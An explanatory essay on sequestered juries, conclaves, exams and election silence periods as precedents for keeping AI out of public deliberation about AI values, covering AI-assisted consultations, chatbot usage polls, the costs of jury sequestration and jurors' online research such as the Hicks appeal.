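# Sequestered Juries, Conclaves and Other Isolated Deliberation as Precedents for AI-Free Deliberation

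## What is isolated deliberation, and why would anyone want it free of AI?

In isolated deliberation, an institution temporarily cuts people off from outside information, persuasion or help while they decide something. Courts do this when they sequester a jury, housing the jurors together under supervision and limiting their contact with family, friends and the news. The Catholic Church does it in the conclave, the closed meeting in which cardinals elect a pope. Bodies that write constitutions or policies sometimes draft them in sessions closed to the press and the public. Examiners take away candidates' phones and notes. Many countries have a silence period, a legally fixed time before or during voting when nobody may campaign or publish polls.

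These practices developed separately and without AI in mind. They are now of interest because of a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Developers need an alignment target, meaning the values, wishes or instructions they build a system to serve. One obvious source is the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), for example, describes a method that gathers people's preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turns them into a written "constitution" and trains a language model to follow it.

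But the public now talks to AI systems whose answers express values. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 3,307 distinct values in hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5, older models from the AI company Anthropic. If conversations like these change what people care about, and developers then ask the same people what values AI should have, the system will have helped set the standard by which people judge it.

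### The feedback problem

Sometimes an AI system openly helps write its own standard. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values, lists "several Claude models" among its authors and states that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves.

More often, AI is part of the procedure for deliberating. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its AI models should behave, to help it revise its Model Spec, the public description of how they are meant to behave. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant read between 5 and 20 invented user requests on contentious subjects, ranked four replies to each that language models had written, gave reasons and rated criteria for a good reply. Another model then ranked the same replies according to its interpretation of the Model Spec, and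 its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI tried two ways to resolve the disagreements. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes to the Spec. In the other, a model proposed changes and tested which of them brought the rankings closer together. OpenAI's internal reviewers chose which changes to adopt.

In *CoVal*, a later account of the same consultation, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) add that participants saw six ready-made criteria for each request alongside the space for their own, and concede that such criteria "may anchor responses". Language-model classifiers also removed answers that looked vague, contradictory or irrelevant. Language models helped to merge overlapping criteria for a shorter version of the results, and people reviewed the merges.

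So AI wrote the options, cleaned the answers and drafted some of the amendments. People did the ranking and took the final decisions, but OpenAI worries that a process with so many automated parts may lack legitimacy. Neither account reports participants asking a chatbot what to think and passing the answer on as their own preference, which would mean AI supplied the preferences too. People do use chatbots in other consultations. Global Research's *What do we do when ChatGPT writes in?* (2025) records its analysts' impression that submitters increasingly use ChatGPT to organise their ideas and help write their submissions. But Wallsten, in *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, ran a detection tool over comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission, the American communications regulator, and found no flood of machine-written text.

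Institutions may also use AI to collect and summarize people's views. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. When Canada consulted the public on its AI strategy, the government received more than 64,600 responses from over 11,300 participants and used AI to help write the official summary. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* criticizes the summary for leaving the relative weight of people's concerns unclear.

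A small piece of mathematics shows why this matters for anyone trying to check alignment. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Write V for what a person values, as a position on a scale, and M for the assistant's picture of it. At each step two things happen:

- the assistant learns about the person: M becomes M + λ(V − M)
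- the person drifts towards the assistant's picture: V becomes V + α(M − V)

Here λ is the speed at which the assistant learns, and α is the strength of its influence. The full model also has friends, chance and the pressure of circumstances acting on V. Without those, and with both rates small, the person and the picture converge on (λV + αM)/(λ + α), where V and M are the starting values. If the person starts at 1, the picture starts at 0 and the two rates are equal, both end at 0.5. A measurement of the match at that point would show perfect alignment, but it would not show that the person had moved as far as the picture had.

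The size of α is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on its being well above zero. In support, Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues, and other work in which the effects of AI dialogues lasted at least two months. They worry specifically about lock-in, where values stop adjusting as circumstances change, rather than about AI persuasion in general. The assistant in their model pulls people back towards a record of their own past, and because people keep using an assistant that agrees with them, person and assistant can lose touch with the world together. They favour alignment that adapts over time, which is very different from deliberating without AI.

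Kanwal and Tran make a related complaint in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). They argue that most alignment work treats human preferences as fixed targets, when people in fact construct their preferences through experience, tools, media and other people. Even asking people what they prefer influences their answer. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. If this is right, people have no pristine underlying values for isolation to uncover.

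The case for keeping AI out must then rest on the narrower ground of independence. A court accepts that jurors arrive with opinions, but it does not let the defendant talk to them privately. An AI system is in a similar position to the defendant when people are deciding what it should be for. The analogy is weakest when a participant consults a chatbot that has a different developer and a different target from the system under discussion.

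### How many people use AI chatbots

How far the loop runs in practice depends on how many people talk to these systems, and about what. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 US adults surveyed between 17 and 23 February 2026 said they use AI chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 question was whether people had ever used one, and it went only to those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The "ever used" wording should, if anything, have caught more people. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily users at 24%, including 4% who describe their use as almost constant.

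Other polls agree on how many people use AI but differ on how often they use it. In Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), an April poll with the research group Epoch AI, 50% had used an AI service in the past week. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports from the same polling series that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. The March figure is a third of what Pew found for daily use a month earlier, so the level depends on how the pollster asks, and the rise within one series is more reliable.

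Most of this use does not appear to be about values. In Pew's February survey, 13% of adults said they get news from chatbots and one in ten said they use them for emotional support. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of adults had gone to a chatbot for information about that year's elections, mostly about candidates or issues. This suggests that most of the public does not yet take its politics from AI. However, the figure counts only people who went looking for election information. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter to a sister may pick up a view about what sisters owe each other without having asked a question about values.

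### What would make deliberation AI-free

Value deliberation is reasoning together about what matters and what to aim at, rather than about what is the case. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, a paper on technology in citizens' assemblies, lists three requirements for deliberation: people offer reasons for their claims, listen to one another with respect, and reach a shared decision. OpenAI's consultation was a survey, which can inform an alignment target without any deliberation. Whether or not AI was involved, it did not meet these requirements, because participants never saw the criteria that others wrote and decided nothing jointly.

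AI-free deliberation is deliberation in which no participant, organiser or briefing text draws on AI while it lasts. The definition has to cover organisers and texts because in cases like OpenAI's, much of the AI's contribution came before the participants began or after they had finished, so taking away their phones would not have prevented it.

Stricter versions also limit prior exposure, meaning what people saw, heard or came to believe before the isolation began. DemNext sees uses for AI in assemblies, but it also warns that people who have explored a topic with a chatbot beforehand "may arrive with answers rather than questions". Any proposal for protected deliberation therefore has to state how long before the deliberation the protection starts.

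### Three jobs for a closed door

Closed doors can serve at least three purposes, which people tend to treat as one. Isolation stops outside information, persuasion or help from reaching the people who are deciding. Secrecy stops outsiders from learning what the group is discussing. Tool withdrawal, as in an exam hall, takes away aids that people would otherwise use to do the work.

A rule made for one of these may do nothing for the others. Members of a drafting committee can keep their proceedings secret and still go home each evening, read the papers, dine with lobbyists and discuss the day's arguments with a friend in general terms. A jury can spend a month in a hotel without news, and its members can still describe their discussion to reporters after the trial if local law allows. An exam candidate who has to leave the textbook outside can still use what they learned from it.

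Exams and juries also differ in how they treat prior influence. Examiners want candidates to have been influenced by the course, whereas a judge treats a juror's prior knowledge of the case as possible contamination. It is not obvious which attitude suits deliberation about values. Someone who came to care about animal suffering after long conversations with a chatbot may have learned something or may have absorbed the model's leanings, and an observer would have trouble telling which.

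Chatbot use also falls into all three categories. A delegate who pastes a draft clause into a chatbot and asks for improvements has sent information out, let influence in and used a tool. If a body bans only leaks, only research or only devices on the table, the delegate could argue that the ban doesn't cover chatbots.

### Four questions for comparing institutions

The same four questions apply to the isolation of juries, cardinals and exam candidates: when does it begin, which channels does it close, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach?

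Jury law shows why the last two need separate answers. Jurors must decide only on the evidence admitted at trial and the judge's instructions. According to National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026), a court that suspects a breach must first establish whether there was misconduct and then whether it influenced the verdict. If a juror used a chatbot, that means finding out which one, what the juror typed, what it answered and how the answer affected the discussion. The court may be unable to determine that effect even when the rule is clear.

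| Institution | When isolation begins | Channels closed | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juries | At the start of the trial | Research and talk about the case | The judge | Inquiry, possibly a new trial |
| Conclaves | When the doors close for voting | Nearly all outside contact | Church officials | Church penalties |
| Closed drafting sessions | When the session opens | Press and public in the room | Mostly the members | Usually reproach |
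| Supervised exams | When the paper starts | Notes, devices and conversation | Invigilators | Lost marks or disqualification |
| Silence periods | Shortly before or on voting day | Campaigning or new polls | Election or media regulators | Usually a fine |

Conclaves and pre-election silence periods are examples of final-phase isolation, which begins only shortly before the decision and after long exposure to outside influence. A cardinal has had years to form opinions of his colleagues before the doors close, and a voter has already sat through the campaign before the silence period starts. Juries come closest to an exception, because in many courts the judge or the lawyers can question prospective jurors about what they have already heard and dismiss some of them. If a citizens' panel on the values of AI screened out people who had used chatbots, it would exclude about half of US adults,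 according to Pew's figures.

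## What did sequestering juries cost, and what happened when courts stopped?

Courts have more experience than any other institution at isolating ordinary people while they make a decision, but they have almost entirely stopped doing it. After the O.J. Simpson trial in 1995, Thomas Munsterman, who directed jury research at the National Center for State Courts, told the Los Angeles Times that he would be surprised to find 100 sequestered juries a year among 150,000 jury trials. Courts stopped mostly because sequestration was expensive and made jurors miserable, rather than because of any finding that isolated juries decided badly.

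Munsterman's figure is an estimate, and at least one survey produced a very different one. *Jury Sequestration*, Welty's guide to North Carolina law, cites a 2008 article reporting that courts sequestered jurors in 24% of all trials. Welty suspects that this figure rests on an exceptionally broad definition of sequestration. He is probably right, since he could not recall a single sequestered jury in his own state.

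### Life in the hotel

When a judge sequesters a jury for the whole trial, the jurors live in a hotel until they reach a verdict, which can take months. Court officers or sheriff's deputies escort them, arrange their meals, monitor their phone calls and family visits, and censor their newspapers and television. A columnist joked in the Los Angeles Times' *Whose Trial Is It Anyway?* that the Simpson jurors lived much like the defendant, with supervised visits and restricted reading. New York law forbids the officers in charge of a jury to talk to jurors about anything connected with the trial (New York State Senate, *Trial jury; when separation permitted*, 2014).

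Courts also have to settle many small questions. Welty cites several from the National Center's guidance for judges: whether to allow conjugal visits, what to do in a family emergency, whether a juror who goes jogging needs an escort, and who pays for snacks between meals.

Sequestration during deliberation starts only when the judge has finished instructing the jurors and they retire to consider their verdict. Until then they go home every evening, with orders not to discuss the case or follow it in the news. This final-phase isolation can't undo the influence of anything a juror picked up at home during the trial. Some judges use partial sequestration, a milder arrangement in which jurors stay together during the court day, including lunch, but go home at night.

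Outside information can reach jurors even in a guarded hotel. Munsterman described one jury whose members so resented their isolation that they built a television antenna out of a coat hanger to watch forbidden programmes. He also thought that living together let jurors influence one another before deliberations began, without breaking the rule against discussing the case. A juror might come back from a day of the coroner's testimony, raise his eyes and ask how many more days of this there will be, which gives the others some idea of how he is taking the evidence. If Munsterman is right, sequestration replaces some of the influence of family and press with more influence from fellow jurors.

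### From locked rooms to publicity

Early courts isolated jurors partly to force a verdict. The old English rule denied jurors food, drink and fire until they agreed, and some American judges still withheld food in the nineteenth century. *Juror Delinquency in Criminal Trials in America, 1796-1996* (King, 1996) describes a South Carolina jury that was locked up on a cold night without food or heat until sympathetic citizens passed supper through a back window. By the middle of the nineteenth century, most courts had stopped withholding food to force agreement, but keeping jurors together was still their main defence against misconduct.

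Sequestering jurors was easy while a trial took a few hours and a bailiff could watch them throughout. As lawyers, expert witnesses and rules of evidence made trials longer, it became a burden, and judges worried that it drove good jurors away. By the 1940s most states let jurors go home before deliberations except in death penalty cases. King adds that the arrival of women on juries in the 1920s turned opinion further against sequestration. Few people wanted women to spend the night locked in a room with male strangers, and until legislatures changed the rules, bailiffs divided the sleeping quarters with sheets and curtains.

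Meanwhile crime reporting had spread from cheap newspapers to radio and television, which gave judges a different reason to isolate juries. In *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the US Supreme Court overturned the murder conviction of Sam Sheppard, an Ohio doctor whose trial had become a press spectacle. The Court held, among other things, that the trial judge should have raised sequestration with the lawyers on his own initiative. It did not require sequestration in every publicized case, and judges still treated it as a last resort. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), they generally ordered it only when jurors' safety was at risk or when inflammatory information surfaced outside the courtroom. Veteran court watchers could recall four sequestered juries in local trials over 25 years. One of them, the jury that tried the cult leader Charles Manson, spent eight and a half months in the Ambassador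 Hotel.

Appeal courts have mostly supported judges who refuse to sequester juries. In the North Carolina cases that Welty collects, the state's Supreme Court repeatedly upheld refusals because the defendant could not show that news coverage had reached or affected the jurors. In one case, the trial judge had brought in jurors from another county and admonished them frequently, and the Supreme Court found those measures sufficient.

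### The New York experiment

Until 1995, New York was the only state that still required judges to sequester deliberating juries in every criminal case. *Five Years of Jury Reform* (Vitullo-Martin, Maxey and Cesarini, 2000), a report for the Vera Institute of Justice, a New York research organisation, put the 1994 budget for sequestration at $4 million for 1,400 juries, or about $2,900 a jury. Over 80% of the money was for New York City.

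The state Legislature loosened the rule in stages. According to the court's opinion in *People v. Marte-Nuesi*, the first change took effect on 5 July 1995. It let judges send deliberating jurors home unless they were considering a class A felony or a class B or C violent felony, the most serious categories of crime. The change was temporary at first. *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* (2001), the court system's account of its reforms, records that the Legislature extended it from March 1997 to June 1999, and then to April 2001. In 2001 the Legislature gave judges the same discretion in the serious cases. *Jury Deliberation; Requirement Of; Where Conducted* (2022) shows that the statute still requires jurors to stay together under the supervision of court officers unless the judge lets them separate.

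The 1995 law required the courts to report on how it was working. Lippman, in *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials*, calculated that the law had saved over $1.85 million. About $1.4 million of the savings came from security, mainly overtime for the officers who guarded jurors, $412,000 from hotel rooms and $35,000 from meals. Lippman found neither the increase in mistrials nor the higher costs that opponents had predicted. He also reported that people who could not have stayed away overnight for family or religious reasons could now serve.

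By March 1997 the change had spared nearly 6,000 people a hotel stay. Two years later the court system counted over 14,000 people spared and nearly $3.5 million saved. The court officers' union had fiercely opposed the reform. Its members stood to lose from it, since three-quarters of the early savings came from security.

The evaluation's evidence of savings is convincing, because they can be calculated directly from what the state stopped spending on rooms and overtime. But the experiment was smaller than the totals suggest. At the 1994 rate, the old rule would have cost about $7 million over the 21 months to March 1997, so the change cut the cost by only about a quarter. The juries still kept in hotels included those in trials for the worst violent crimes, where press attention and threats seem most likely.

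The before-and-after comparison of mistrials cannot isolate the effect of ending sequestration, because New York was remaking its whole jury system at the time. In January 1996 the state abolished the automatic exemptions that had kept about a million people out of jury service, and it later raised jurors' pay. Either reform could have changed who sat on juries and how they behaved, so it is also hard to say how much of any gain in representativeness came from ending sequestration. Judges also chose which juries to send home, and presumably picked the ones that worried them least. In addition, the courts assessing the reform had urged the Legislature to adopt it.

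Mistrials are also a crude measure of outside influence. A juror might go home, hear her brother-in-law's opinion of the defendant and come back persuaded. Unless she tells someone, the trial ends normally and the figures don't record the influence. The evaluation can rule out a surge in exposed tampering or abandoned trials, which would have been hard to miss with thousands of jurors going home during deliberations.

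The result is also limited because New York's mandatory rule covered only deliberations. Judges could already let jurors go home every night before then. Ending the rule could have done little harm even if isolating jurors from the first day is worthwhile.

### The Simpson jury

The best-known case of isolation from the first day is the trial of O.J. Simpson, the former football star acquitted in Los Angeles in October 1995 of murdering his former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman. Money Digest's *How Much Did The OJ Simpson Trial Cost Taxpayers?*, citing the county auditor, gives 265 days of sequestration and $3,041,161 in jury expenses, or about $11,500 a day. Some of that may not have been spent on sequestration, but the Los Angeles Times' *County's Costs in Simpson Trial Reach $7.1 Million, Official Says* attributed $2.1 million to sequestration alone by the end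 of July, with two months of the trial left.

The jurors took sequestration badly. One juror, Lionel Cryer, said it made him "stir-crazy", and he needed hospital treatment for high blood pressure during the trial. According to Law & Crime, when Judge Lance Ito would hear the jurors' complaints only in court, at least 13 jurors and alternates arrived dressed partly or wholly in black in protest.

They then took about four hours to acquit, or three according to the Los Angeles Times' *Simpson Not Guilty*. Some lawyers and social scientists blamed sequestration for the quick verdict. Neil Vidmar, who studied juries at Duke University, did not see how the jurors could have evaluated both sides properly in that time. Paul Rothstein, a law professor at Georgetown, said that sequestration "breeds a kind of insanity" and that judges should trust jurors to live at home and ignore what they hear. The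 jurors did want to leave. Ito did not read the verdicts until the next day, and Cryer said the extra night in the hotel was a crushing disappointment.

The jurors might have reached the same verdict if they had taken longer. Munsterman believed that they had in effect been deliberating for months through looks and remarks, and so had spent far more than four hours arriving at a common view. They may also have found the prosecution's case weak and seen little to discuss. Other experts said that longer deliberations might have left the verdict unchanged but given the public more confidence in it. Cryer was unsure whether isolation followed by a quick verdict was better or worse than letting jurors go home and accepting the risks.

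Los Angeles County had reportedly not sequestered a jury since Simpson's when Welty wrote, after the 2011 trial of Casey Anthony, a Florida mother acquitted of murdering her two-year-old daughter. Welty cites an estimate of $360,000 for sequestering Anthony's jury. That is far less than the Simpson bill but over a hundred times what New York had budgeted for an ordinary deliberating jury.

There is less survey evidence on the strain than the anecdotes might suggest. The National Center for State Courts' *Through the Eyes of the Juror* (1998) surveyed over 1,300 judges, jurors and people who had reported for jury duty without sitting on a case. The judges ranked sequestration for an entire trial as the second most significant source of juror stress, with an average score of 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 4. They were giving their opinion of what jurors go through, and many were probably rating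 sequestration by reputation because it had become so rare. About a third of everyone who reported for duty said they had felt some stress, and few had clinically severe symptoms.

The researchers attributed much of the stress to unpredictability and a lack of control. They therefore advised judges to mention the possibility of sequestration at the start of jury selection, explain how it would work, and give people time to arrange childcare and pack a bag.

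### Who leaves when the judge announces it

Warning prospective jurors early about sequestration also gives them time to ask to be excused. American judges can grant a hardship excusal to people for whom service would cause serious difficulty, and weeks in a hotel are much harder for some people than for others. Vitullo-Martin and colleagues found that in New York, women, disabled people and members of some religions asked to be excused from sequestered juries disproportionately often.

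In the Simpson case, the prospective jurors who stayed were less educated and more often underemployed than those who left, according to the journalist Jeffrey Toobin. A summary of his book by the Center for Excellence in Preaching recounts that Ito told them to expect sequestration and a trial lasting months. Many educated people with good jobs asked to be excused, and Ito let them go, often without asking questions. Some of those who stayed seemed almost to be auditioning for a place. This is one writer's impression, and the length of the trial alone might have driven many of the same people away.

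The worry goes back at least to 1859, however, when a New York court quoted by King warned that a strict rule against letting jurors separate would deprive the public of "the services of the most reliable jurors". Jury service would then fall to people too poor to pay the fine for staying away. Welty cites reporting that jurors also tend to drop out during sequestered trials because of personal hardship, which uses up the alternates.

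Sequestration can therefore affect a verdict before anyone is isolated, by changing who serves on the jury. It also makes sequestered juries harder to compare with others, because they contain different kinds of people. Anyone who asked members of the public to live apart for weeks while deliberating about something else should expect a similar problem, and a worse one if people were free to decline.

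### Which side does it help?

Lawyers disagree about which side sequestration favours. Some say it favours the prosecution, because jurors spend their days in the care of court officers, whom they associate with the police. Jurors can grow fond of the officers who drive them around and bring them dinner, even under a rule against discussing the trial. The argument is plausible, but its proponents offer no comparison of verdicts to support it. The most famous sequestered jury acquitted, as did Anthony's, but two notorious trials prove very little either way.

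The rival account is that isolation helps the defence by shielding jurors from publicity, which often hurts the accused. Newspapers may report a confession or a criminal record that the jury is not supposed to know about. Some defence lawyers have acted as though they believed this account. In 2002 David Westerfield stood trial in San Diego for kidnapping and murdering a girl named Danielle van Dam, amid intense local coverage. His lawyers repeatedly asked the judge to sequester the jury, and the judge refused. Cohn, in *Sequestration Would Be Best in Westerfield Trial*, called the refusal unwise. New York's courts also let defendants waive mandatory sequestration, which makes most sense if the rule existed partly to protect them.

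But lawyers' requests show only what they expect to happen. In one of Welty's North Carolina cases, the prosecution and the defence jointly asked the judge to sequester the jury because of publicity about the execution of another man from the same county. The judge refused, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the refusal, saying it was "pure speculation" which side such publicity would favour.

Jurors' resentment may not consistently favour either side. Saunders and Brodsky argue in *Keeping a Jury Involved During a Long Trial* that bored and angry jurors rely on their prejudices, and that lawyers can turn the anger against the defendant, the prosecution or, as may have happened in the Simpson trial, the police. On this view, isolation makes verdicts depend less on the evidence, but the effect would be hard to detect in conviction rates because errors in opposite directions could cancel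 out.

No study appears to isolate the effect of sequestration on verdicts. Comparing the verdicts of sequestered juries with those of other juries would not isolate it, because judges reserve sequestration for notorious or dangerous cases, which also differ in their evidence, their length and the people willing to sit through them. New York was better placed than anywhere else to measure the effect, since before 1995 it sequestered deliberating juries in ordinary cases too. Yet Vitullo-Martin and colleagues, looking back on decades of the mandatory rule, remark that nobody had ever shown it to be effective. When the Legislature relaxed the rule, it let each judge decide which juries went home. Had the courts chosen those juries at random, they could have measured the effect by comparing verdicts.

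## Do jurors obey the ban on looking things up, and can courts tell?

Some jurors look things up despite the ban, and courts rarely find out unless another juror tells them. This matters more now that most jurors go home every evening to their phones and laptops. England began letting jurors go home during deliberations in 1994, at about the same time as New York. In *Criminal Trials*, a lecture marking his retirement as one of the country's most senior judges, Leveson (2019) recalled courts hunting for hotel rooms late in the day, because juries then had to stay together once they began deliberating. Some juries now deliberate for days or weeks while living at home.

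### The rule and the reasons for it

Jurors may draw on their general knowledge and experience of life, but during the trial they may not look for information about the case or discuss it with anyone outside the jury. The English Court of Appeal's *Rosa Hicks & Ors v R* (2026) quotes two reasons for this from an earlier judgment. Open justice entitles the defendant and the public to know what material the jury considered, and the prosecution and the defence must each have a fair chance to answer that material.

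Both reasons apply even when the information is correct. In a 2025 case that the court discusses, jurors asked to examine a rucksack that the defendant said was not his. Inside they found a credit card in his partner's name, which nobody had noticed before. The jurors had not broken any rule, but the appeal judges quashed the conviction because the defendant had had no chance to explain the card. By the same reasoning, jurors could not consult a chatbot even if it never made a mistake.

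English courts used to punish jurors' research only as contempt of court, meaning disobedience to the judge's order. In the best-known case, a juror named Dallas searched online and found that the defendant had once been tried for rape and acquitted. She told her fellow jurors, who told the court usher. The judge discharged the jury and the complainant had to give evidence again at a retrial, according to *Contempt of Court*, a consultation paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Dallas went to prison for six months.

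Parliament has since made research a crime in its own right, as the Law Commission recommended. Under section 20A of the *Juries Act 1974*, a juror commits an offence by intentionally seeking information that she knows, or ought to know, may be relevant to the case. This includes searching a database and "asking a question". Section 20B makes it a separate offence to pass the results on to another juror. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The law in Queensland is much narrower. The Australian legal journal *Hearsay* points out that its specific offence covers only inquiries about the defendant, so judges have to treat any other research as contempt.

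American judges give similar instructions and can also punish disobedience as contempt. They differ from English judges mainly in how they treat the verdict. The NDAA, the American association of district attorneys, explains that under Supreme Court precedent, courts must presume prejudice when a juror is exposed to outside information. The defendant then gets a new trial unless the government shows that the exposure was harmless. The English Court of Appeal makes no such presumption and considers whether what the juror found makes the conviction unsafe.

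### What jurors and judges report

Cheryl Thomas, who studies juries at University College London, surveyed 668 jurors in 62 cases after they had given their verdicts, as part of a report for the Ministry of Justice described in *Jury Fairness* (2010). According to Luft's *MoJ report*, 5% of jurors in ordinary cases and 12% in high-profile ones admitted looking online for reports of their case. More jurors admitted seeing information online than searching for it, according to *Do media reports influence juries?*, a news story archived by News Sniffer. Perhaps they did come across it by accident, since a famous trial is hard to avoid, but it is also easier to admit seeing information than searching for it.

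Those percentages are for individual jurors. The share of juries affected could be much larger, because an English jury normally has twelve members. If each juror had an independent 5% chance of looking things up, the chance that at least one of the twelve did so would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. At 12% it would be about 78%. The real share of juries is likely to be lower, because the chances are probably not independent: jurors are more tempted to look things up in some trials than in others.

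For her next, smaller study, Thomas's team questioned 239 jurors straight after their verdicts in 20 London cases, according to another story kept by News Sniffer. Thomson Reuters' *Almost a quarter of jurors confused about rule on internet use* (2013) reports that 23% misunderstood the rule. Most of them, 16% of the whole sample, thought the rule was stricter than it was and believed they could not even check their email. Another 5% thought there were no restrictions on their internet use, and 2% thought they could research the case as long as it did not influence their judgment. So about 7% were wrong in a way that could damage a trial.

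In the same study, 6% of the 239 jurors said they had looked up legal terms used in the case. Only 1%, or two or three people, said they had looked up the people involved, and 1% said they had viewed the crime scene on a site such as Google Earth. These figures do not show that jurors had become more obedient since 2010, because Thomas asked different questions of a different mix of juries.

Thomas then designed and tested a plain-language notice about jurors' duties, which every juror in England and Wales now receives. In later evidence to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, she said that thanks to the notice almost 100% of jurors understood their legal responsibilities. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't measure whether jurors obey the rules. Thomas said that if jurors understood the rules and still ignored them, there would be stronger grounds for prosecuting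 them.

American researchers have more often asked judges. In 2011 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed 508 judges, and 30 of them (6%) had detected jurors using social media to communicate during a trial or deliberations. In a follow-up survey, 33 judges (7%) had, according to *Jury's Still Out on Juror Internet Use* (2014). The Center's *Jurors' and Attorneys' Use of Social Media* (2014) reports that Facebook had become the most common channel. Of the judges who described what they had detected, 17 of 28 mentioned it, compared with 9 of 30 two years earlier.

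The 6% is the share of judges who had caught at least one juror misbehaving, not the share of jurors who misbehave, and a judge may preside over a great many jurors. The question also left out jurors who silently read a news site. In *Jurors and New Media Research Highlights*, the National Center for State Courts asked 867 judges and lawyers more broadly about any juror misconduct involving new media. Two hundred of them, or 23%, had encountered it in their own cases, and 91 had encountered it more than once. However, people who had encountered misconduct may have been more likely to answer.

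A paper published by the State Justice Institute (SJI) cites a Reuters analysis of court records that found at least 90 American verdicts challenged over jurors' internet use between 1999 and 2010, half of them in the last two years of that period. That is tiny compared with Munsterman's figure of 150,000 jury trials a year. The paper concedes that most estimates of the problem are barely better than anecdote.

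### Why both kinds of count are too low

Thomas asked jurors shortly after they had served whether they had disobeyed a judge, so some who had done so presumably kept quiet. At the other extreme, JD Supra's *Understand Your Jurors' Online Reality* mentions an anonymous online survey in which 56% of jurors admitted researching issues related to their trial. That figure deserves little weight without details of who answered and exactly what they were asked. Anonymity might have made people more honest, or the survey might have attracted jurors who had done such research.

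Detected cases miss a different group, jurors whose searches go unreported, because a court usually learns of a search at home only if the juror mentions it and somebody else reports it. Thomas found that jurors were less willing to report a fellow juror's misuse of the internet than to report bullying or suspected jury tampering, because they felt uncomfortable reporting it.

Jury secrecy also makes breaches harder to detect. Section 74 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* makes it an offence to disclose what jurors said or how they voted while deliberating. The law allows disclosure to an official investigation into a juror's conduct, and appeal judges can hear evidence that outside material reached the jury. But a juror who has just been warned never to talk about the deliberations may not know about these exceptions, or may not want to rely on them.

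### Seven searches in six minutes

The *Hicks* case shows how far an investigation can get when a juror does speak up. In July 2024 police arrested Just Stop Oil climate activists who had planned a protest at Heathrow Airport. Nine stood trial at Isleworth Crown Court in early 2025 for conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. The jury knew that a tenth, Rory Wilson, had already pleaded guilty.

The judge, Hannah Duncan, warned the jurors against research at the start of the trial and regularly after that. Each juror also had Thomas's notice, with its picture of a prison gate. In her summing-up, Duncan told them not to look up other protest cases. They began deliberating on 17 March and went home each night. By the 19th they said they were "going around in circles" on eight defendants. They acquitted the ninth unanimously, and at 11.34 that morning the judge told them she would accept majority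 verdicts on the rest.

That evening, between 7.50 and 7.56, a man the court calls Juror 5 searched Google seven times for Rory Wilson's name. He opened pages from Just Stop Oil, the BBC, the *Standard*, the *Daily Mail* and a site supporting imprisoned activists. The next morning he told other jurors about his research. One woman said she didn't want to hear it. Another juror reportedly replied that it no longer mattered, since they had written down their verdicts the day before. Just before noon the jury convicted the five people who later appealed, by 11 votes to 1.

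Only Juror 4 complained. He had wanted to acquit everyone from the first day. He did not tell the judge at the time, although the notice required him to report any breach immediately. He rang a defence solicitor late that night, and the solicitor properly passed the message to the judge without replying. Juror 4 then rang the court's jury office, where the member of staff could not discuss deliberations and had to ask for instructions. Four days after the verdicts, he sent a written account to the Registrar of Criminal Appeals.

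The police arrested Juror 5 in May 2025 and took two phones, a laptop and an iPad. He declined to answer questions. The forensic laboratory would accept only two devices, so the police sent the phones and returned the laptop he used for work and his daughter's iPad. They could get into only one of the phones. It contained the evening searches and others from two weeks earlier, when he had looked up the lead prosecutor without anyone noticing. The police contacted several other jurors, and none recalled or admitted hearing about any research.

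Juror 5's own behaviour gave good reason to think he had done research that did not show up on his phone. He had told the other jurors that Judge Duncan was the youngest woman to become a judge of her rank, but the only searches for her on the phone were from after the trial. He said he had researched one of the defence lawyers, but the phone had no record of such a search. He had also mimed typing on a keyboard, and promised "juicy information" to friends on the jury when they went for a burger afterwards.

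The Court of Appeal accepted that Juror 5 might well have used another device, and criticised the police investigation as unsatisfactory. The appellants' barrister asked the judges to resolve the gaps in the evidence in her clients' favour, by analogy with a 1721 case in which a man withheld a jewel and the court valued it as if it were of the finest quality. The judges refused. A real possibility that a juror had been biased would have been enough, without proof, but they would not speculate about what Juror 5 might have read on a device that nobody had examined.

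The judges dismissed the appeal in June 2026. The pages they could see contained little that might prejudice a juror. Some helped the defendants, who had wanted the jury to know how much coverage their protest received. The defendants had also told the jury about their own previous convictions, so he had no hidden criminal record to find. And the jury's notes to the judge suggested that the verdicts were largely settled before he picked up his phone. The judges thought Juror 4's honesty both helped and hurt the appeal, because if he was reliable about what he had heard, that was probably all there was to hear.

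The argument about timing is persuasive, because research on Wednesday evening cannot have caused a majority that existed on Wednesday morning. The inference from Juror 4's account is weaker, because he was at odds with the rest of the jury and was not invited for the burger, so he was poorly placed to know what Juror 5 told his friends. The court correctly replied that there was no evidence of private discussions of the research, but the people who could have supplied it had told the police they heard nothing.

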